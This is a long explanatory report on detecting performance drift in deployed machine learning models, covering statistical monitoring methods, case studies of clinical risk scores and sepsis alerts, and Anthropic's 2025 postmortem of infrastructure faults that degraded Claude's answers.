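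The method fails under concept drift because the proofs assume that the relation between input and answer stays the same. It can also fail under covariate shift if the deployed model was poorly trained. Plausible models then disagree so much on the old data that their maximum disagreement may not rise on the new data, even though performance has dropped. When this happens, the monitor detects the drop about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many cases it examines.

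The argument that more disagreement means lower accuracy also has a gap. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most the distance itself, and the condition never holds when the inputs have shifted. The guarantee against false alarms covers shifts that leave disagreement unchanged, but a harmless shift towards unfamiliar cases can still set off the alarm.

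The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where a model was known to do worse on new data. The table compares its detection rates with those of Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that trains new models during monitoring, and of black box shift detection, which compares outputs as the Toronto monitor did.

| New data | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 50 cases | D3M, 200 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Output comparison, 50 cases |
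|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% | 46% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% | 12% |
| Lymph node slides from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 87% |

The method detected nearly every drop with 200 cases, but its results varied widely with fewer. For heart patients, the standard deviation across ten training runs was 33 percentage points at 50 cases.

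These figures probably overstate D3M's performance. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs whose false alarm rate on held-out data was below 10%, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. They also chose the monitor's settings partly by how well it detected the shift being tested. A hospital could also check the false alarm rate before release, but it could not tune a monitor on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

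Another test used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days, as the Toronto model did. The researchers trained a model on data from before mid-2017 and then monitored it in each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then gradually mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Performance fell, and all the methods they compared detected the change, as a simple check of the patients' ages would have.

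### Checking again and again

A team that has labels, even late ones, can measure performance directly, but it has to decide how often to check. The weekly tests in the earlier example used separate data each time, but false alarms also build up when a team repeats a test on one growing dataset. Random variation moves the average slightly as cases are added, and each check is another chance to find it past the cut-off.

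An ordinary test at a fixed level, if repeated as data arrive, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The distance between the observed and true averages, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating, and its peaks slowly grow without limit, so they eventually pass the usual cut-off of 1.96. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) shows that the false alarm rate approaches 100% as data accumulate, and is already more than twice the intended level by 10,000 observations. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that it may be impossible to tell from the data alone that someone has tested this way, without knowing when they looked and why they stopped.

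Some monitors raise false alarms simply because they check too few cases at a time. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors once a day for 30 days on census data that had not changed. One was the population stability index, a common industry measure that sorts values into bins and adds up the changes in each bin's share. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. Its standard threshold of 0.2 is the same for any number of cases, and 50 cases spread over ten bins leave only about five in each. Maximum mean discrepancy almost never raised a false alarm, but with default settings it almost never detected a real shift either. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, with less than one false alarm a month on average and a detection rate of up to 90%.

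A common way to handle repeated testing is to divide the permitted error among the checks. If the first check gets half of a 5% allowance, the second a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds 5%. But the tenth check then gets only 0.005%, and the monitor can hardly detect anything. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that slower ways of dividing the allowance also lose power, because they don't account for the overlap between checks, even though each day's dataset contains nearly all of the previous day's.

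They use a bound that is valid at all times instead, meaning that the probability of its ever being wrong, at any check, stays below a chosen level. One way to construct such a bound is with a bet. Suppose the limit is an error rate of 10%, and a bettor starts with a stake of 1. Each error by the model doubles the stake, and each correct answer reduces it by a ninth. If the true error rate is 10%, the bet is fair:

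0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

At lower error rates, the bettor loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, the stake in a fair or losing bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. A team can therefore check the stake after every case, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 70 cases on average.

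Running a similar bet against every possible error rate gives a lower bound, which is the smallest rate that the bets have not ruled out. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

L > U + ε

where L is the lower bound on the error rate in use, U is an upper bound on the error rate before release, and ε is the tolerated increase. U allows for the limited size of the original test set. In one of their simulations, 1,000 test cases put U about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and ε was five points. With those margins, a model that made 10% errors in testing would set off an alarm only when L passed 17.5%.

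*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compares the two approaches in 1,000 simulated surveys with no real effect. Each simulation tested the data after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while tests valid at all times kept the false positive rate below the intended 5%.

These bounds need no assumption about the kind of shift, because labels reveal concept drift as readily as any other change. If the error rate keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track its average since monitoring began, which responds slowly to failures that begin late.

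Starting a new test at every case avoids this problem but weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 cases. To guarantee 10,000, a team has to set δ to 0.01%, so each alarm requires stronger evidence.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues tried to run the sequential test without labels (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024). A second model predicts the size of the first model's error on each case, and the monitor tracks the share of cases with a high predicted error. The second model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it mostly ranks cases with large errors above those with small ones. In tests on four datasets, the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors but still flagged between 40% and 90% of the cases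 with high errors. Usually, fewer than a quarter of the flagged cases were flagged wrongly.

The false alarm guarantee depends on another assumption, that cases the second model wrongly flags do not become more common. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests, but nobody can check the assumption during deployment without labels. The monitor would miss the drop at the second flu hospital because the inputs there have not changed, so the second model would predict the same errors as before.

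### Correcting many estimates with a few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones. A separate labelling model supplies provisional answers for all the cases. Comparing the deployed model's outputs with those answers gives an estimated error rate, and the labelled cases show how far off that estimate is.

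Suppose the estimated error rate is 6% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On another 200 cases, which people have labelled, the estimated rate is 7% but the true rate is 11%. The labelling model has therefore missed four points of error, and we add them back:

6% + (11% − 7%) = 10%

The 200 labels alone would give an error rate of 11%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. How much the correction improves on this depends on how many of the cases flagged by the labelling model are real errors. It flagged 14 of the labelled cases, and 22 were actually errors. If all 14 are real errors, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, which would take about 500 labels without the unlabelled cases. If ten are real, it is 2.0 points. If none are, it rises to 3.0 points, and the team would have done better to use the 200 labels alone.

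The method therefore weights the labelling model's answers according to how closely they matched the true errors in earlier data. It puts the corrected estimates into the same kind of sequential test that Podkopaev and Ramdas use. The false alarm guarantee holds however poor the labelling model is, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones. If staff mainly label cases that users have complained about, the correction will be too large.

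In the first case study, the researchers monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the photographs. A larger network supplied the provisional answers, and each time step included one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at around step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor without labels never raised one. When the researchers used the classifier's own confidence instead of the larger network, and a different measure of error, the new method again raised an alarm at around step 760, compared with 790 for the monitor that used only the labels.

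In the second case study, the deployed system was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions from five public test sets. A second language model acted as the judge and supplied the provisional answers. The questions got harder from step 200, and the average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500 with the judge and 530 without it.

Better judges gave earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and step 450 with GPT-4.1. When the weight on the judge's answers was fixed instead of adjusted, the alarm with Qwen2.5-VL-3B came at step 528, almost as late as with labels alone. The researchers had made the questions harder by keeping those that another Qwen model got wrong, so the smaller Qwen judges may have made many of the same mistakes. Because new labels correct the judge at every step, the method should also cope with a judge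 that changes over time.

The researchers report similar results for a medical language model that began receiving questions from other fields. They also simulated a radio receiver, which gets some labels without extra effort because the transmitter regularly sends symbols the receiver already knows.

The correction brings modest gains. Even with it, the image monitor needed 160 more labels to raise the alarm after the error rate had crossed the limit. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter setting would delay the alarm further. The correction can also slow detection, because a corrected estimate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The bound then has to allow for a wider range of values, and a weak labelling model may not make up for that.

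### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The right repair depends on the cause, as it did at the app company with the outdated user information. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week, the records show much less listening. People may be listening less, in which case more of them are likely to leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and entered zeros, in which case those users are as likely to stay as before.

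The team may need to retrain the model or adjust its probabilities if behaviour has changed, but if the matching has failed, the team needs to repair it. Retraining on the faulty records would train the model to treat many people with no recorded listening as satisfied customers. After the repair, the model would underestimate the risk for people who really had stopped listening.

The two causes also call for different ways of estimating current performance. Reweighting old cases assumes that the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old labelled one and copies its label, which assumes that only the recording has changed. Leest and colleagues tested both methods on subscriber data. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are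 right.

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming a changed population | Assuming changed recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than reusing the old score. When both changes happened together, neither technique worked.

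Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both changes on old data with known labels. If the logs show that 60% of current records have lost the user's age, the software deletes age from the same share of old records and fills the gaps as the live system does. It reweights the old records to match the current population, using only variables that the fault has not affected, such as country. It then runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known labels. This estimates how well the model would have done on the old cases under today's conditions.

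A team can estimate how much repairing a fault would improve performance by running the test again without that fault. It can use these estimates to decide what to repair first, since the size of a fault is a poor predictor of the damage it does.

The researchers tried this on datasets covering subscriptions, taxi trips, loans and 12 other prediction tasks, with faults they had added. For subscribers with missing data, the combined method's estimate of the F1 score had an average error of 0.07, compared with 0.11 for reporting the old score and 0.10 for reweighting alone. The combined method was usually the best, but for loans with missing data, the old F1 score was slightly closer to the truth. Taking the changed population into account improved the average estimate of a repair's benefit in every reported combination of dataset, fault type and measure.

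These tests assumed the team had already identified each fault. When the researchers added four faults at once and hid some of them from the method, the estimates got worse with each additional hidden fault. Reweighting also assumes that people who are alike on the unaffected variables still behave as they did before, so the method cannot reproduce concept drift within those groups.

A simulated 12-week deployment shows how the tests might guide repairs. The simulation included five deliberate faults, and labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, user profiles failed to load for a large share of subscribers, but fixing this would have helped little. The most useful repair would have been to correct a change in how the system classified payment methods. In week 9, the test correctly identified fixing the currency units as the best repair. Without reweighting, the test predicted that this repair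 would make the model slightly worse. In week 12, updating old listening data would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more of the subscribers about to leave.

The method missed the sharp drop in week 8. Performance would have fallen that week even without the added faults, and the share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. In a real deployment, the team would have waited 37 days for the labels that revealed the drop.

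## Veterans' risk scores and hospital sepsis alerts: checking predictions against outcomes

Once outcomes are known, a hospital can compare them directly with the predictions, but the comparison can mislead. Precision, the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome, can fall simply because the outcome has become rarer. A correct warning can also look like an error if treatment prevents the outcome. Both problems arise in systems that American hospitals use every day.

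### Five years of a risk score for veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score to find patients who may need extra support. A logistic regression estimates the probability that a veteran in primary care will be hospitalized or die within 90 days, and the software converts that probability into a percentile rank from 0 to 99. Version 2.5, trained on records from 2016, went into use in January 2019.

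*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) checked that version against 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. The researchers recalculated the December score for each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with outcomes the following March. In practice the agency produces scores weekly, but monitoring always runs 90 days behind because nobody can fully check a score sooner. Feng and colleagues suggest watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

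The researchers counted veterans who scored 90 or more as flagged, a threshold several of the agency's offices use. The table restates their results per 10,000 veterans.

| | December 2016 scores | December 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had the outcome | 182 | 142 |
| Flagged, did not have it | 817 | 857 |
| Not flagged, had the outcome | 194 | 154 |
| Not flagged, did not have it | 8,805 | 8,845 |

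The article puts precision at 18.3% for 2016 and 14.3% for 2020, and the counts in the table give almost the same figures. The number of flagged veterans is 999 in both years, because a percentile threshold always selects the top tenth. Sensitivity, the share of veterans with the outcome whom the score flagged, stayed at about 48%. What changed was the outcome rate, which fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. The three quantities determine precision:

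precision = sensitivity × outcome rate / share flagged

If sensitivity had stayed at its 2016 value of 48.4%, the lower outcome rate alone would have reduced precision to 14.4% (0.484 × 2.97/9.99), which accounts for nearly all of the four-point drop. Even a perfect score that flagged a tenth of veterans could have reached only 30% precision in 2020, compared with 38% in 2016.

Kolla and colleagues also report 18,288 more false positives. To get this figure, they multiplied the rise in the false positive rate (the share of veterans without the outcome whom the score flagged) by the number of veterans without the outcome in the final year. The actual count rose by less, from about 456,000 to 470,000, because the number of veterans in the study fell.

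The study associates the drift with the pandemic, but the timing fits only partly. Precision fell from 18.4% for the December 2018 scores to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores. This was the largest drop in any year, and it falls between the two shorter periods that the study compares, 2016 to 2018 and 2019 to 2020. The 90-day follow-up for the late-December 2019 scores ended in late March 2020, only about two weeks after the first American lockdowns began. That overlap is too short to easily explain why the outcome rate was a fifth lower than the year before.

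### The same results against different limits

Whether the score got worse depends on the measure. Suppose the agency had set an acceptable bound of two percentage points of deterioration on each of these:

| Measure | 2016 | 2020 | Beyond the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 18.3% | 14.3% | Yes |
| F1 score | 26.6% | 22.0% | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 48.4% | 48.0% | No |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.8% | No |
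| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% | No |
| Share of unflagged veterans without the outcome | 97.8% | 98.3% | No (improved) |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures, because a score that flagged nobody would have been more accurate than the real one in both years, at 96% in 2016 and 97% in 2020.

The right choice depends on what staff do with the list. If they want to reach as many veterans heading for hospital as possible, the list worked as well in 2020 as in 2016. But if every flagged veteran received an expensive visit, the agency would have paid for seven visits to reach one such person in 2020, up from five and a half in 2016.

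Some offices also judge the quality of care by the share of flagged high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the group it described did change. Among the flagged veterans who had a visit, the proportion who neither entered hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

The probabilities behind the ranks did become less accurate. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both years, but by 2020 this was about a quarter higher than the actual outcome rate. AUROC remained stable, so the model still ranked veterans about as well as before. Recalibration, which rescales the probabilities, could correct the overestimate, but if it keeps veterans in the same order, the flagged list and its precision will not change.

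### Inputs that shifted without explaining the drop

The researchers identified likely contributors to the drift by how far an input's distribution had moved and how much weight the model gave it. Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and albumin tests. Retraining the model on the 2016 data without the likely contributors did not reduce the drift on any measure, but the article's abstract describes demographic, healthcare use and laboratory variables as "significant contributors to drift".

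The claim in the abstract is therefore stronger than the experiment supports. Removing inputs probably didn't help because, by the formula above, any score that flags a tenth of veterans and keeps the same sensitivity loses precision when the outcome becomes rarer, whatever its inputs. The experiment doesn't entirely rule out the removed variables as a cause of the lost precision, since the remaining inputs may carry some of the same information.

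### Sepsis alerts in early 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of health records software, released a model to predict it, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan, a score of 6 or more set off an alert.

In April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

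Cancelled operations explain part of that rise. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the share would have reached 14% even if nothing had changed among the remaining patients. The 410 additional alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from the model misclassifying COVID-19 as sepsis, or from both. The study did not measure accuracy, so its results can't show how much each contributed. But nurses had to respond to all the extra alerts, and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

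The model had performed poorly even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the developer's figure. It set off alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, with a precision of 12%, yet missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, it identified only 183, equal to 7% of all patients with sepsis.

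Part of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise. If the definition changes between two checks, the model could therefore appear to have changed when it hasn't.

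### Counting only the warnings that come first

A sepsis alert is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the original Epic model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations in three ways, each time excluding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
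|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The signs were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already ordered them. For alerts before any of these signs, precision was about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis (4.9%), so those alerts gave staff almost no information about which patients had sepsis.

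This way of scoring leaves less data for each prediction. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on record was 22 at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when patients met the criteria. To estimate the effect, the researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that more than half of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 came from predicting earlier, with less information.

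Epic replied through Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. Such studies test whether care improves when hospitals use the model. Hospitals cannot learn this by monitoring predictive performance.

### The updated model at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a different type of model, made of many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. The study set each health system's threshold so that the model caught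 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Sepsis rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

The original model did worse everywhere, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and precision between 7% and 14%. When the researchers counted only predictions made before staff suspected sepsis, the new model still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

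Outcome rates affect precision here too. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as at Oregon, with the same error rates, precision would have been about 50%.

These figures count each visit once, by whether any score crossed the threshold. When the researchers counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, precision at Michigan was 3%, and staff across the four systems would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports six false alerts for every true one, counted by hospitalisation. A limit on precision means little unless it specifies whether it counts hospital visits or individual scores.

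The 60% sensitivity was also calculated without some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts caught about 42% of all cases there.

The alerts may also have affected the outcomes. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case and the alert more likely to look correct. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and that all four systems already had alerts from the original model. This makes a large distortion less likely. But during the study, the original model ran in the background and only the new model's alerts reached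 staff, so any such effect would have favoured the new model.

### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

Treatment can also distort results in the other direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure holds, the prediction is counted as an error.

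The table shows how large the effect can be for a made-up model that flags 100 of every 1,000 patients. Staff treat all the flagged patients and nobody else.

| | Treatment has no effect | Treatment prevents half of cases | Treatment prevents 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
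| Apparent precision | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The model makes the same predictions in every column, but it looks worse as the treatment becomes more effective. If the hospital retrained it on these outcomes, the new model would learn that patients with the warning signs rarely fall ill. It would then give them low scores, and staff might stop treating them.

The results in the middle column could also occur if the treatment is useless and the illness has become less common among flagged patients, so that only 20 of them would have fallen ill even without treatment. The hospital's outcome counts would be the same in either case.

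Comparing flagged and unflagged patients can sometimes help show whether successful intervention caused a drop in precision. If care prompted by the CAN score had prevented many admissions, the outcome should have become rarer mainly among flagged veterans. Between 2016 and 2020, its rate fell by 22% among flagged veterans and by 21% among the rest, so successful intervention is unlikely to explain the drop in precision.

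Acting on predictions can also make a bad model look good. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies a form of life support to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients, the hospital withholds the treatment, the patients die, and the prediction appears correct. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival. Checking predictions against outcomes would show excellent performance throughout.

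Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how successful treatment can make a predictive model appear less accurate in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, apparent sensitivity fell by about 40% of its true value and apparent precision by about 65%, although the model had not changed.

### Finding outcomes that the model did not affect

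The simplest solution is to hide the predictions from doctors. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, did this for a year at Amsterdam University Medical Centers with a model that predicted whether blood cultures from emergency patients would grow bacteria. Admission rates drifted outside their usual range, while monthly AUROC stayed within its control limits. But AUROC varied from 0.68 to 0.86, with only about 34 positive cultures a month, and limits wide enough to include that range would miss a moderate decline. Patients also don't benefit from a hidden model, so this approach mainly suits the period before launch.

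After launch, a hospital can restrict monitoring to patients whom staff did not treat. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show that this can work if the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk. Overall accuracy or AUROC would be misleading because untreated patients mostly have low scores.

The method is valid if, among patients with the same prediction, staff choose whom to treat for reasons unrelated to who would fall ill. If the reasons are related but recorded, the monitor can adjust for them. The method can also detect changes if the bias stays constant. Suppose nurses treat the patients who look worst, so that untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% fall ill only 30% of the time. If that figure later drops to 20% while nurses choose patients in the same way, it is still too low for the whole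 group, but the ten-point change is real. If the figure drops because nurses get better at spotting the sickest patients, the change is a false alarm.

In a test on surgical records, the monitor raised an alarm during the pandemic about a model that predicts nausea after operations. A version of the model that the researchers kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

The more staff trust the model and treat the patients it flags, the longer it takes to check its precision using only untreated patients. Detecting a fall in precision from 40% to 30% takes 353 flagged patients per window, by the formula for case counts given earlier. If a hospital flags 100 patients a week, collecting 353 untreated ones takes about seven weeks when staff treat half of those flagged and about 71 weeks when they treat 95.

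A hospital could instead withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and measure the model's performance on outcomes its alerts hadn't influenced. But those patients could miss treatment that would have helped them. If true precision has dropped to 30%, about 106 of the 353 patients in the current window would fall ill, and a treatment that prevents half of cases would have spared 53 of them. Ansari and colleagues warn that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once a tool is part of standard care.

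Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that giving doctors a score for every patient can do more harm than withholding some scores. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Women with high scores take aspirin and fewer of them develop the condition, so a new score fitted to their outcomes would underestimate the risk for all later patients. Withholding scores from the doctors of some women, called a holdout set, confines the harm to those women.

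The holdout set must be large enough to train an accurate score but no larger than necessary. Under assumptions that include gradual drift, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total cost grows no faster than N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population. With eight times as many patients, this bound is only four times as high, so the maximum cost per patient halves. If the hospital never updates the score, or updates it on treated patients, the cost grows in proportion to N. Large health systems therefore have the strongest case for a holdout set.

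Ansari and colleagues try to avoid withholding anything by calculating what would have happened without the model:

true precision = observed precision − E/a

Here a is the share of patients flagged and E is the change in the overall outcome rate that the model caused. In the middle column of the table above, 3% of all patients fell ill instead of 5%, so E is −2 points. A tenth of patients were flagged, so the correction adds 20 points to the observed 20% and recovers the true 40%.

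Nobody observes the 5%, so the hospital has to estimate E. It multiplies the effect of treatment on those treated by the share of patients treated, then subtracts the same product for the period before launch. In the example, treatment lowers the risk by 20 points for 10% of patients, and nobody received it before launch. An error in the estimated effect makes the corrected precision wrong too. If the hospital thought treatment lowered the risk by only 10 points, it would calculate a corrected precision of 30%.

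Estimating the effect requires records of everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that the records are complete. The correction worked in simulations, but it applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not cover Epic's model, which updates its score throughout the stay.

Another approach is to separate drift caused by the model from drift with other causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that alter their own outcomes, describes a method intended to do this, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection.

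### Who does the checking

All of these methods need someone to choose the measure, collect the outcomes and act on the result. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, informatics specialists and legal experts about who does this work. Nearly all of them knew that models get worse over time, but none described a well-resourced, structured programme for maintaining them. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and that its first rule was to check each model at least once a year.

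People often discovered failures by chance. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Michigan's nurses noticed the surge in sepsis alerts much sooner, but a surge is easy to see. A model that fails for a small group of patients is harder to catch, because each nurse may meet only one or two of them and treat each case as isolated.

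The interviewees disagreed about who should be responsible for monitoring. A computer scientist thought that it was not a machine learning researcher's job and that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software to take it on. A legal expert compared leaving it to doctors with sending every football player off the field except the goalkeeper. Some hospitals train junior engineers to do the work, then lose them to better-paid jobs.

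Owens and colleagues also argue that institutions have a reason not to look for harm, since they may not be held liable for harm they didn't know about. The interviews support this only indirectly, because participants spoke mainly of a fear of being left behind. The researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts, so the views they heard may not be typical.

One informatics specialist proposed applying the rules for hospital laboratories to AI. Each American laboratory must check that a test works locally, even if the test has federal approval, and a named director is responsible for the results. The director can delegate the work but must document it, and inspectors visit the laboratory. A hospital with a similar post for AI would have one person responsible for deciding when to pause an alert, instead of relying on nurses to complain.

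## Claude in 2025 and 2026: faults that the provider's tests missed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, also learned of problems from complaints. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users reported worse answers while the company's own tests found nothing wrong. Each time, engineers eventually traced the reports to three separate causes, none of them in the models. The provider of a chatbot rarely finds out whether an answer was right, unlike a hospital, which can wait for outcomes and compare them with its predictions.

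### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. It sells access through its own programming interface (API) and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that any change to this infrastructure needs checking on every platform and configuration.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started mistakenly sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for requests of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

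The software also tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so a user whose first message was misrouted was likely to get poor answers to the next ones too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misrouted message. The rest had none, and the reports contradicted each other. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

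The second fault came from a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The third fault occurred when new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, which translates a model's code into instructions for the chip.

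| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Routing corrected from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Setting reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Code reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

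The fix for the routing fault reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, six weeks after the fault began. The rollout on Bedrock was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

### How a repair exposed the compiler fault

To write text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token when running on TPUs. The model calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Two steps that should have identified the same token as the most likely could then produce different results, which caused the software to drop that token. The engineers added a workaround.

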